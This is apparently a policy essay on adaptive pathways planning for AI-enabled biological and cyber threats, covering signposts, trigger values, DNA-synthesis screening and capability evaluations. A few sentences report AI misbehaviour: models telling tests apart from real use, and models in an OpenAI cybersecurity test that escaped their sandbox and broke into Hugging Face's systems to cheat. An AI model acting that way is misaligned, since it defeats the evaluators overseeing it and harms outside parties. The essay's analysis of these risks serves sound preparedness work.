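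Screening and vaccines need different triggers. A vaccine program can start only when someone has identified the pathogen, but by then it is too late for screening to prevent the attack. Screening needs an earlier trigger, such as evidence that AI models can guide people without specialist training through producing a pathogen. With a lead time of a year or more, a cautious authority would start work on screening without waiting for a trigger.

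### What to do at once and what to hold back

Adaptive policymaking, one of the two approaches that the 2013 method combined, has four types of action that start immediately and four that wait for a trigger. Suppose the authority's basic plan against cyberattack is to get every hospital to install updates promptly.

Some updates will interrupt the hospitals' work, so the authority pays for spare machines to test them on. This is a mitigating action, which reduces a likely harm of the plan itself. A faulty update could also disable every hospital at once. Nobody knows how likely that is, so the authority requires offline backups. This is a hedging action, which guards against an uncertain harm. A seizing action takes a likely opportunity, such as using current AI tools to look for flaws in hospital software. A shaping action improves the plan's chances of success, for example by persuading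 AI developers to give defenders early access.

Among the actions that wait for a trigger, defensive ones leave the plan unchanged. For example, the authority inspects hospitals if they start skipping updates. Adding an emergency patch team once monthly updates are too slow would be a corrective action. If automated testing becomes cheap enough for weekly updates, the authority can move to them as a capitalizing action. Reassessment, which the 2013 method does not list among its triggered actions, would be necessary if most attackers were using unpublished flaws, since installing published fixes faster would then no longer be a sensible basis for the plan.

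Adaptive policymaking left open how to choose between hedging now and waiting for a trigger. A reasonable rule is that an important measure should start now if its lead time is longer than the warning the authority can count on. For AI, that warning depends largely on the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. A patch campaign that takes a few weeks may be able to wait, but mask stocks and screening probably can't.

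Politics also affects which first steps to choose. Haasnoot and colleagues advise drawing two to four preferred pathways for people with different values and looking for steps that the pathways share. In the IJsselmeer case, people who trusted government control, markets or environmental protection could all accept more efficient water use as a first step. People who disagree about regulating AI models might agree to start with a patch team or a stock of masks.

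### Keeping tailored options open

A tailored measure belongs on the map only if the authority could start it when the trigger fires. This often takes modest preparation many years in advance. The Dutch case study found no need for a large rise in the lake's level before about 2080, but suggested adopting planning rules now so that new buildings would not make a later rise impossible.

Legal powers are the equivalent for DNA-synthesis screening. If Congress passed a screening law before an emergency, it would remove the wait for legislation, probably the least predictable part of the lead time. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists congressional gridlock among the main obstacles, even though screening has support from both parties and from industry. Hopkins also recommends using federal purchasing rules, and notes that foreign suppliers might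 adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

Vaccines require manufacturing capacity that is idle or that producers can quickly convert. Manufacturers in Africa are expanding their capacity, but the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat warns that the wider system depends on a few funders. In 2025 the United States closed both Project NextGen, a vaccine and treatment program, and a group of research centers developing antiviral drugs. Companies have also dropped candidate treatments when outbreaks faded. If nobody maintains an option on the pathway map, it can become unavailable without anyone deciding to drop it.

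Standing contracts save the time it takes to negotiate prices and deliveries in a crisis. A health ministry could reserve vaccine production, and a cybersecurity agency could retain emergency patch crews. The Secretariat reports that a G20 panel has recommended surge financing with clearer triggers, so that money arrives early in an outbreak. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want the US government to develop tests and standards for open-weight models now, because it could not produce them at the last minute and might ban the models instead.

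These preparations cost money even if the threat never comes, but they give the authority more time to decide. A contract that cuts three months from a vaccine's lead time lets the authority wait three months longer for evidence before committing to that vaccine.

### Adding, moving money and retiring

Switching to a tailored defense may mean adding it to the generic one, moving money to it, or retiring the generic one. On the metro map, switching can look like only the last of these, because a passenger who changes lines leaves the old train behind. The 2013 method allows all three, since planners may start, alter, stop or expand actions in response to a signpost.

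The usual choice is to add new measures to existing ones, which makes sense when a generic defense is close to its tipping point for one threat but still works against others. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of road safety, where seatbelts, airbags, crumple zones, speed limits and campaigns against drunk driving accumulated over the years. Deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing.

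Moving money from generic to threat-specific measures requires stronger evidence, because it weakens protection against other threats. In an invented example, $10 million spent on a vaccine would prevent 5,000 deaths if one particular pathogen caused the next airborne outbreak, and none otherwise. The same money spent on masks would prevent 500 deaths in any airborne outbreak. The vaccine is the better purchase only if the chance that the outbreak involves that pathogen is above 500/5,000, or 10 percent. Planners under deep uncertainty may not agree on the exact chance, but they may agree on whether it is above 10 percent. Once a laboratory has confirmed the pathogen, the case for moving money is much stronger.

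The authority should retire a generic defense only if other measures cover every threat it covered, or if it does more harm than good. For the second reason, many organizations have stopped making staff change their passwords every few months, because people responded by choosing weaker ones.

Such cases are rare, partly because tailored defenses often depend on generic ones. A patch campaign achieves little in a hospital that has no list of its computers and no routine for updating them. Masks and ventilation give vaccine makers more time, and surveillance identifies the pathogen they need to target. Generic defenses can also be slow to rebuild, and they are the only protection left if the authority has prepared for the wrong threat.

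### When a tailored defense misses its target

An attacker can respond to a tailored defense by changing methods. After a successful patch campaign, criminals may stop exploiting software flaws and instead trick staff into giving up their passwords with convincing, personalized emails. The patches don't help against that, and the campaign may even have made things worse if it took technicians away from training staff and checking logins.

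DNA-synthesis screening has similar gaps. In the article that 王 relays, Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy doesn't cover machines already in laboratories and that people can alter DNA in many other ways. She considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in both natural and deliberate pandemics.

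The U.S. Senate bill could narrow some of these gaps. It would help suppliers detect split orders, let officials quickly add dangerous sequences to the list on a provisional basis, and require a review of the rules at least every two years. Secrecy can also help. Monrad and colleagues include among their goals keeping attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through.

The threat can change even without an attacker who adapts. CEPI notes that new variants of the COVID-19 virus were still evolving five years after the pandemic began. In a deliberate attack, the first identification might also be wrong or incomplete, for example if the attacker released two pathogens and laboratories found only one.

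The authority can limit the damage from such mistakes by committing in stages, with a small first order of vaccine and a larger one once the identification is confirmed. It also has to watch for signs that attackers are getting around the new defense. After a patch campaign, it could count successful attacks and how many of them used the flaws the campaign covered. If attacks using those flaws fall but the total stays the same, the attackers have probably changed their methods, and another patch campaign for the same kind of flaw would do little good.

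## Choosing what to monitor

A count of successful attacks shows whether a defense still works, but it rises only after people have been harmed. Planners who want earlier warning need to monitor what happens before an attack. Many such signals are available, though most are harder to interpret than tide gauge readings.

### From the laboratory to the attack

A dangerous capability usually passes through several stages before it hurts anyone. It first appears in a model in a developer's laboratory. The developer then releases the model, normally as an online service that the developer can monitor and restrict. The capability spreads as competitors catch up, prices fall and someone publishes an open-weight model with similar skills. Eventually people try to use it for attacks, and some succeed.

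Each stage offers possible signposts. The earliest are available while a model is still in training. One is pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text after the first training phase. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after that phase. But it doesn't reflect the second phase, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a model could gain a dangerous skill with no change in its pretraining loss.

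Capability tests come next, usually around the time of release. Planners can start with the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research by the UK government's AI Security Institute on more than 30 leading systems. Trials with novices, which compare people who have a model's help with people who have only the internet, are closer to real misuse.

Once a model is on the market, planners can watch for open-weight releases and track the price per task. As a hypothetical example, if the computing cost of finding one exploitable software flaw fell from $10,000 to $10, almost any criminal could try it, not only well-funded attackers. The last signposts are evidence that criminals are using AI, and actual incidents.

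Earlier signposts give more time to act but predict harm less reliably. In 2018, Haasnoot and colleagues made a similar distinction for flood planning. Environment signposts, such as sea level, track outside conditions that could make a plan fail. They tend to give earlier and clearer signals because they are near the source of the change. Performance signposts, such as flood damage, track whether the plan is meeting its objective. Officials find performance signposts more convincing, although many other things affect them.

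The Thames planners linked the two kinds with their model of Barrier closures. Nobody has a comparable model for estimating the number of attacks from a test score, because that number depends on who is using the AI. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares an attacker's money, skills and equipment to a ladder with missing rungs. AI may supply some of the rungs, but whether they are enough depends on which ones the attacker already had. A score that means little for a novice can therefore mean a lot for a state laboratory.

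Late signposts have the opposite problem. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, describe how informative a signpost is with a simple product:

*informativeness = relevance × observability*

A signpost's relevance is how well it tracks the uncertainty that matters to the plan, and its observability is how well planners can determine its value from noisy data. A signpost that does very badly on either is almost useless. The number of AI-assisted biological attacks is as relevant as a signpost can be, but such attacks are so rare that planners can learn very little from a count of zero, and it may be too late to respond by the time the first one occurs.

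Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but it is often unclear whether the attacker used AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, partly from AI companies' own security analyses. It also notes that systematic data on AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail remain limited. An AI company can see misuse of its own service, but not an attacker's use of an open-weight model on a private computer.

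### What makes a signpost useful

Haasnoot and colleagues want signposts to be measurable, timely and reliable. This means that someone can observe the signpost and its critical value, the signal leaves enough time to put the next measure in place, and false and missed alarms are both unlikely. They also want signposts to convince decision-makers and fit the institutions that would have to act. Planners should be able to name the decision that each signpost would affect.

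AI signposts also have to be hard to manipulate, a requirement flood planners could mostly ignore. A developer may prefer a low score on a test if a high score would oblige it to add safeguards, and criminals hide their methods. The table rates four candidate signposts on these criteria, based on rough judgment.

| Signpost | Measurable | Timely | Reliable | Tied to a decision | Hard to manipulate |
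|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick capability tests | Good: cheap to run on every model | Good: possible before release | Poor: a high score doesn't show that anyone could cause harm | Fair: developers use them to choose safeguards, but public defenses rarely depend on them | Poor: the developer often chooses and runs the test |
| Trials with novices | Fair: expensive, and need many volunteers | Poor: stronger models appear before the results | Fair: close to real use, but small trials can miss large effects | Fair: could justify public spending if the result is clear | Good, if outsiders run them and register the design first |
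| Open-weight releases | Good: public events | Fair: too late for restricting access, but possibly in time for other defenses | Fair: show who can get a model, but not what they can do with it | Good: show when access restrictions stop working | Good: difficult to hide |
| Criminal use and incidents | Poor: many cases stay hidden | Poor: harm has often begun | Fair: few false alarms, but many missed ones | Good: officials are likely to act on them | Fair: attackers hide their tools |

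AI developers mostly monitor the top row. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies and gave 10 of them 10 percent or less for monitoring outside conditions, such as attackers' abilities or the falling cost of getting a model to perform. An authority that relied on their monitoring would therefore learn little about how a capability was spreading or who was using it.

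### Tripwire capabilities

Someone has to define a dangerous capability before anyone can test for it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses the term "tripwire capability" for one that could pose a catastrophic risk and would therefore require strong, possibly expensive safeguards. A tripwire capability is the "if" in an if-then commitment, which is a promise to have specified safeguards in place if an AI model has a specified capability.

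Karnofsky proposes several criteria for a tripwire. The capability should be one that might appear fairly soon, and there should be a plausible account of how it would lead to harm. It should carry at least a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The description of the capability should be specific enough to guide the design of a test. The safeguards should also be difficult to put in place, because a developer can add easy ones as soon as a risk looks plausible. The same reasoning applies in pathways planning, where measures with short lead times don't need early triggers.

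He suggests six candidates:

- advising a nonexpert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon
- helping states with moderate resources develop such weapons as well as a team of top experts could
- raising those states' cyber operations to the level of the leading intelligence services
- finding or exploiting valuable new software flaws much faster
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
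- automating AI research or greatly speeding it up

Karnofsky calls the list a sketch and thinks the case for very high damage is probably weaker for the two cyber capabilities than for some of the others.

Companies' definitions are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes phrases such as "meaningful uplift", a real increase in what a user can do, because the policies don't specify how large the increase must be. Karnofsky would address this by pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For the first tripwire, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon.

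Limit evals are slow and expensive, so developers would mostly use cheaper tests of skills that a model would need to pass the limit eval. A model that fails a cheaper test would very probably fail the limit eval too, so these tests can provide good evidence that a model is safe as long as models keep failing them. Passing a cheaper test is much weaker evidence that a model would pass the limit eval, because the model may still lack other necessary skills.

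### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

In September 2023, Anthropic introduced a policy of pre-set capability thresholds. In February 2026 it wrote that these thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). In some cases its models had clearly approached a threshold, but its staff could not establish whether they had crossed it.

Anthropic's main example of what it called the "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.

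Anthropic adopted the relevant safeguards anyway, as a precaution. But it had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and its uncertainty weakened the public case for action, which was one of its reasons for changing the policy in 2026. This ambiguity would be a bigger problem for a public authority, because a company can add filters to its own model on a suspicion, but a legislature voting on DNA screening or a stockpile will want better evidence.

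Clearer definitions help, but a model can still perform well on a test without posing a matching danger. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) fixed their criteria before testing how useful an Amazon model was for planning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They specified who counted as a nonexpert, which attacks were serious enough to include, and how they would decide whether the model had helped. Specialists then graded plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Some instructions reached expert level across the four domains, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools in only one. A planner using instruction quality as a signpost would have had alarms in all four. Gupta and colleagues recommend keeping such preliminary signals separate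 from confirmed findings of risk.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published trial of AI help in a physical biology laboratory. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had very little laboratory experience. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous content. The others had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modeled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

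The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). This difference is too small to be meaningful, and no single task showed a statistically significant difference across all participants.

Other results hint at a modest benefit. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, they added a pooled analysis, which suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI was a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

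This is not good evidence that a biological trigger can wait. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Many participants also got less from the models than a determined attacker might. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill in using them are changing. On the other hand, the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

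The models tested are also older now. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. The paper appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. If the result had been alarming and a government had waited for it before starting a DNA-screening program with a lead time of 340 days, like the current American one, the program would have been complete about 19 months after the first session.

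Novices have gained much more from AI on computer-based work. CSIS cites a study in which nonexperts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports another in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on a set of digital biology tasks as those with only the internet. The difference could mean that hands-on skill is a lasting barrier, or that written work improves first and laboratory work will follow. Only a newer trial could show which is right, and its results would also soon start to go out of date.

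### Other ways for measurements to fail

A test stops being useful as a signpost when most models score near the top of its scale. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a biosecurity test, used by major AI companies, on which leading models already match or exceed human experts. Test makers respond with harder versions. *LABBench2* (2026) introduces a replacement for an older biology test and reports that models' accuracy was 26 to 46 percent lower than on the original. A harder test leaves room to measure further improvement, but its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones, so a trigger based on the old test can't be applied to the new one.

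Weak testing can also hide a capability. CSIS points out that results vary greatly with testers' prompts, tools, time and expertise. A test therefore shows only the minimum a model can do, and a more patient attacker may get more from it. The danger can also grow after release as users find better methods, so testers have to keep testing older models as well as new ones. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could leave dangerous capabilities undetected.

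Models also sometimes cheat on tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. The break-in was much better evidence of what the models could do than their scores, which would have been useless for measuring performance on the intended tasks.

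The number of publicly disclosed software flaws is a lagging signpost for cyber capability. People who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker in private and publish the details once a patch is ready. By then, the AI model that found it may have been in use for months. The count also leaves out flaws that attackers keep to themselves, and it rises when defenders search harder, which is good news. A better signpost would be the number of serious flaws that AI tools have found but nobody has fixed. Software makers could report this figure confidentially to a government clearinghouse, without revealing where the flaws are.

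### What to do about unclear readings

One remedy is to combine signposts. Haasnoot and colleagues argue that in a complex system, a single signal is unlikely to justify changing a strategy. But Raso and colleagues warn that signposts that depend on each other can give false confirmation. For example, scores on five written biology tests may all rise because of the same improvement in a model's general knowledge, so passing all five is not much more alarming than passing one.

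Choosing signposts from different stages is better because some are informative only in combination. A very capable model behind strong safeguards might not call for new public defenses, and neither might an open-weight model with weak biology skills. An open-weight model that passes the hard biology tests is more likely to call for them. An authority that monitored only test scores or only releases would miss that combination.

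Expert panels can weigh conflicting evidence and consider dangers for which no test exists. For example, when the ten experts in the Delta Programme's signal group gave an early warning that sea-level rise might accelerate, the programme commissioned more research and left its construction plans unchanged, a sensible response to a weak signal. But experts can be badly wrong. Before the novice trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the central tasks. They greatly overestimated both the success rates and the benefit of AI.

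Planners can put more trust in evidence from a company if outside evaluators have access to what happens inside it, because manipulation is harder, but the evidence may still be difficult to interpret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company also planned to give outsiders access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows the benefits and limits of such access. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations,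 and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to read it.

The most cautious remedy is to treat the inability to rule out a capability as the trigger. Karnofsky argues that once a model does well on the hardest practical tests, developers should assume it may well have the tripwire capability and act accordingly. Several companies went further and acted before any such test. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 these companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

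This rule makes missed alarms less likely but false alarms more likely. Nobody knows how many of the models that testers could not clear have the capability, but if it were one in five, to invent a figure, four out of five alarms would be false. The safeguards of 2025 may have been a response to a false alarm. The novice trial found no significant benefit from models of that period, but it was too small to establish that the alarm was false. Once every leading model passes the quick tests, every release sets off the trigger, and it no longer helps anyone decide when to act.

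Whether a false alarm is acceptable depends on the response it triggers. A developer that adds a filter may frustrate some legitimate biologists, but it can loosen the filter later. A government that orders millions of doses of the wrong vaccine can't get the money back, and may struggle to win support for the next order. "We cannot rule it out" is therefore a reasonable trigger for safeguards that are easy to reverse and for preparatory work, such as drafting contracts or running a better trial, but expensive tailored defenses need stronger evidence.

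Sometimes that evidence won't arrive in time. *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time* (Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, 2019) advises planners to look for a better signpost if theirs can't keep both false and missed alarms acceptably low. If there isn't one, it suggests using measures that work across many futures and don't need a trigger. Biological threats from AI may now be such a case, which strengthens the argument for buying masks and improving ventilation now.

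## Setting the trigger value

Once planners have a signpost they trust, they must set its trigger. If the signpost changes at a steady rate, the safety margin is that rate multiplied by the time needed to put the new measure in place, as in the example of the hospitals' updates. If the sea rises 5 millimeters a year and a new barrier takes 30 years to build, the margin is 5 × 30 = 150 millimeters. If the old barrier is no longer adequate at one meter of sea-level rise, work on the new one should start at 850 millimeters.

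Small errors in the estimated rate do limited damage. If the sea rose by 6 millimeters a year instead, it would use up the margin in 25 years and the new barrier would be five years late. Planners would have most of those 25 years to notice the problem and speed up the work.

### Why exponential growth changes the answer

Some measures of AI capability grow exponentially, which means that they double at regular intervals. One example is the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need for them. Suppose that this length doubles every 3.6 months, and that a country's generic defenses fail once attackers have models that can carry out 60-hour hacking tasks. (The 60 hours are invented.)

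For a year's warning, the trigger has to be about 6 hours, or 10 percent of the dangerous level of 60 hours, because growth speeds up as the level rises. Multiplying the current rate of growth by 12 months, as a flood planner would, gives a trigger of about 18 hours, or 30 percent of the dangerous level. Models would get from 18 hours to 60 in just over six months.

When growth is exponential, the safety margin is therefore a ratio, and each additional 3.6 months of warning halves the trigger value. Models at half the dangerous level are only one doubling, or 3.6 months, away from it, though they may look further.

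### The rule

The full rule also has to include the adaptation buffer and the delays before anyone acts. It uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| T | Capability level at which generic defenses fail once it is widely available | 60-hour tasks |
| τ | Trigger: the level in leading models at which the authority starts the next measure | To be calculated |
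| D | Time in which capability doubles | 3.6 months |
| B | Adaptation buffer, until the capability is widely available | 5.5 months |
| M | Monitoring delay, until the authority knows that a model has reached the trigger | 3 months together with A |
| A | Decision delay, until the authority orders the measure | 3 months together with M |
| L | Lead time, until the measure protects people | Depends on the measure |

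The clock starts when a leading model reaches τ. The new defense is ready after M + A + L months. Meanwhile, leading models improve from τ to T, which takes log₂(T/τ) doublings of D months each. Most attackers get the same capability B months after that. The defense is ready in time if

*B + D·log₂(T/τ) ≥ M + A + L*

If M + A + L is no longer than the buffer, the authority can wait until a leading model reaches T, so τ = T. If it is longer, the latest safe trigger is

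*τ = T·2^(−(M + A + L − B)/D)*

The rule uses leading models because an authority that waited for wide availability would lose the whole buffer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends basing security policies mainly on demonstrated capabilities instead of widespread deployment. It adds that real-world barriers affect whether a capability helps attackers. The rule accounts for those barriers by setting T higher when a capability is harder to turn into an attack.

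### Three measures

A targeted patch campaign might take two weeks. Monitoring and deciding add three months, for a total of 3.5 months. That is two months less than the 5.5-month buffer, so the authority can wait until a leading model reaches T.

For a measure that takes 12 months, the total is 15 months, which is 9.5 months longer than the buffer. That difference is about 2.6 doublings, so the trigger is about T/6. The authority has to start when leading models can do tasks of just under 10 hours, although its generic defenses will hold until attackers can do 60-hour tasks.

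A measure that takes 36 months would have a trigger of about T/630, or a six-minute task. A model's success at six-minute tasks is almost no help in predicting when models will manage 60-hour ones. The two levels are more than nine doublings apart, which would take 34 months at the assumed pace but 65 months if capability doubled every seven months. No usable signal exists that early, so the measure belongs in the baseline, which the authority carries out at once.

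Planners have to judge how far ahead they can extrapolate when they set a trigger. If they are willing to extrapolate over three doublings, they can rely on a trigger only for measures that take up to about 13 months to put in place. They should start slower measures now, find a way to speed them up, or do without them.

According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), if-then commitments specify who acts and how without anyone having to predict when a threshold will be crossed. This is true of the patch campaign, whose trigger is T whether progress is fast or slow, but not of the 12-month measure, whose trigger depends on D, a forecast.

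### If progress is faster or the buffer shorter

Both D and B are uncertain. The table changes one of them at a time and keeps monitoring and deciding at three months.

| Assumption | Two-week measure | 12-month measure | 36-month measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 3.6, B = 5.5 | T | T/6 | T/630 |
| Faster progress (D = 2) | T | T/27 | T/110,000 |
| Slower progress (D = 7) | T | T/2.6 | T/28 |
| No buffer (B = 0) | T/2 | T/18 | T/1,800 |
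| Longer buffer (B = 12) | T | T/1.8 | T/180 |

The doubling time matters most for slow measures. The buffer also matters for fast measures, because without it even a two-week measure needs an early trigger. The buffer could be zero if the leading model were open-weight, or if attackers stole it or could get around its safeguards on the day of release.

An authority can't do much about D, but it can shorten its own delays. A month saved on monitoring, deciding or building has the same effect on the trigger as an extra month of buffer. If the authority cut 3.6 months from the 12-month measure, it could wait until the capability was twice as high and would have better evidence when it decided.

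A response can take longer than the doubling time and still be adequate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important capability changes with the time society needs to respond, but cautions that a slow response doesn't prove that safeguards are inadequate, since the size of each change and the existing safety margin also matter. The 12-month measure takes far longer than one doubling, yet it is ready in time if the authority starts it at T/6.

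### What the rule takes for granted

The rule is based on smooth growth, but capabilities can appear abruptly. If one model is just below the trigger of T/6 and the next is six times as capable, the second model sets off the trigger and reaches T at the same time, and the authority has only the buffer left. One protection is to divide the trigger by the largest jump planners consider plausible. If a new model might be four times as capable as the last, the trigger for the 12-month measure falls from T/6 to about T/25.

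It also assumes that one scale captures the danger. An attack may require several skills that improve at different speeds, in which case the trigger should follow the skill attackers are likely to gain last. Doubling also has to make sense on the scale, as it does for task length but not for a test score that can't exceed 100 percent.

Finally, it assumes that planners know T. Because growth is exponential, the defense is only 3.6 months late if the true T is half the estimate. Getting people to agree on T may be the larger problem. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avert a climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold for disaster, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that published AI thresholds also differ substantially between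 developers. An authority could reduce the disagreement by setting a cautious working value of T and a date for reviewing it.

### How likely the threat has to be

The rule gives the latest time to start but doesn't show whether the measure is worth its cost. The simplest test is the cost-loss model. A measure costs C, and if the threat arrives, it avoids a loss of V. If p is the probability that the threat arrives, doing nothing costs p × V on average. The authority should therefore act when

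*p > C/V*

For a measure that costs $2 billion and would avoid a $40 billion loss, the threshold is a 5 percent probability of that loss. As in the choice between masks and a vaccine, experts only need to agree on whether the probability is above the threshold.

A threshold of 5 percent means accepting many false alarms. If the authority acted every time the probability was just above it, about 19 out of 20 measures would prove unnecessary. That policy would be right on these figures but hard to defend in public. As Mengesha points out, false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Planners can include lost credibility in the calculation. If each false alarm did $1 billion of damage to later efforts, the threshold would rise from 5 percent to about 7 percent.

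The cost-loss model treats the decision as a choice between acting now and never acting. When there is still time for another test before the latest safe trigger, waiting may be better, because the result could show that the measure is unnecessary and so save its whole cost.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A noisy signpost sometimes crosses the trigger when there is no threat and sometimes stays below it when there is one. Lowering the trigger produces more false alarms and fewer missed threats, and raising it does the opposite, so reducing both requires a less noisy signpost.

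Suppose that the threat has a 10 percent chance of arriving, and that the measure again costs $2 billion and avoids a loss of $40 billion. The authority can choose between two trigger values. The low trigger catches 80 percent of real threats but also fires in 20 percent of cases without one. The high trigger catches 50 percent and fires falsely in only 5 percent. (All these figures are invented.)

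| Policy | Average spending on the measure | Average loss from missed threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | $0 | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Always act | $2.0 billion | $0 | $2.0 billion |
| Low trigger | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.3 billion |
| High trigger | $0.2 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.2 billion |

The high trigger is worse than always acting, although it looks more rigorous. When it hasn't fired, the chance of the threat is still 5.5 percent, which is above the threshold for action. If the measure cost $20 billion instead, the high trigger would be the cheapest of the four policies, though only slightly cheaper than never acting.

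People will disagree about how to balance false alarms against missed ones, because the two often harm different people. Raso and colleagues therefore regard the choice of signpost as mostly technical and the choice of trigger value as partly political. In AI defense, developers and taxpayers would pay for most false alarms, while a missed alarm could harm anyone.

### Prepare, commit, deploy

Planners can avoid staking everything on one trigger by dividing a measure into stages. In the first stage the authority prepares, for instance by drafting contracts, settling legal powers and testing designs. It then commits by placing orders and building capacity. In the last stage it deploys the measure. For a 36-month measure that takes 18 months to prepare, 12 to build and 6 to deploy, the rule gives these triggers:

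| Stage | Time left until people are protected | Trigger | On the 60-hour scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 36 months | T/630, so start now | 6 minutes |
| Commit | 18 months | T/20 | 3 hours |
| Deploy | 6 months | T/2 | 31 hours |

A measure that was too slow for any trigger now has two usable triggers. The trigger for committing is still awkward because the authority has to spend large sums when leading models are more than four doublings from the dangerous level. The authority should therefore move as much of the slow work as it can into the cheap first stage.

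Preparation is worthwhile even for unlikely threats. If it costs $50 million of the $2 billion, and later evidence will show clearly whether the remaining spending is necessary, preparation pays off when the threat's probability is above about 0.13 percent, or 1 in 760. With less reliable later evidence, the threshold would be higher, but probably still far below 5 percent.

Each stage can also require a different strength of evidence. In their 2018 paper on monitoring, Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading a trend by the probability that chance alone would produce one at least as strong. They call a signal strong if this probability is below 5 percent, moderate between 5 and 15 percent, and weak between 15 and 25 percent. A weak signal can be enough for research and preparation, while large investments normally need a strong one. However, they say planners may have to act on a weak signal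 if a measure takes 20 to 30 years and being late would be very harmful, especially if projections point the same way.

AI planners rarely have enough data to set such percentages, but they can ask for a stronger kind of evidence at each stage, such as quick tests before preparing a measure and a controlled trial before committing to it.

Deep South Challenge's *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate* (2021), a guide from New Zealand, distinguishes an early signal, when planners review whether the plan is still meeting its objectives, from the trigger, when they start the next actions. The review gives them a chance to discover a lapsed contract or lost budget while there is still time to fix the problem.

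### Standing down

A plan also needs rules for ending a measure, or a false alarm could cost money for years. An authority should set these rules before anyone has a job or a contract that depends on the measure.

The value for stopping should be lower than the value for starting. Otherwise, a signpost that hovers around the trigger would make the authority start and stop repeatedly. The cost-loss model also supports a lower stopping value, because most of the money has already been spent. A $2 billion stockpile that costs $200 million a year to maintain and would avoid a $40 billion loss is worth keeping as long as the threat has more than a 0.5 percent chance of arriving each year.

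AI capability is unlikely to fall back below a trigger, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. The authority is more likely to stand down because better generic defenses have raised T, or because a better trial has shown that the original alarm was false. If better defenses quadrupled T, they would delay the trigger by two doublings, or about seven months. The authority could then pause some tailored measures, but it would soon need most of them again.

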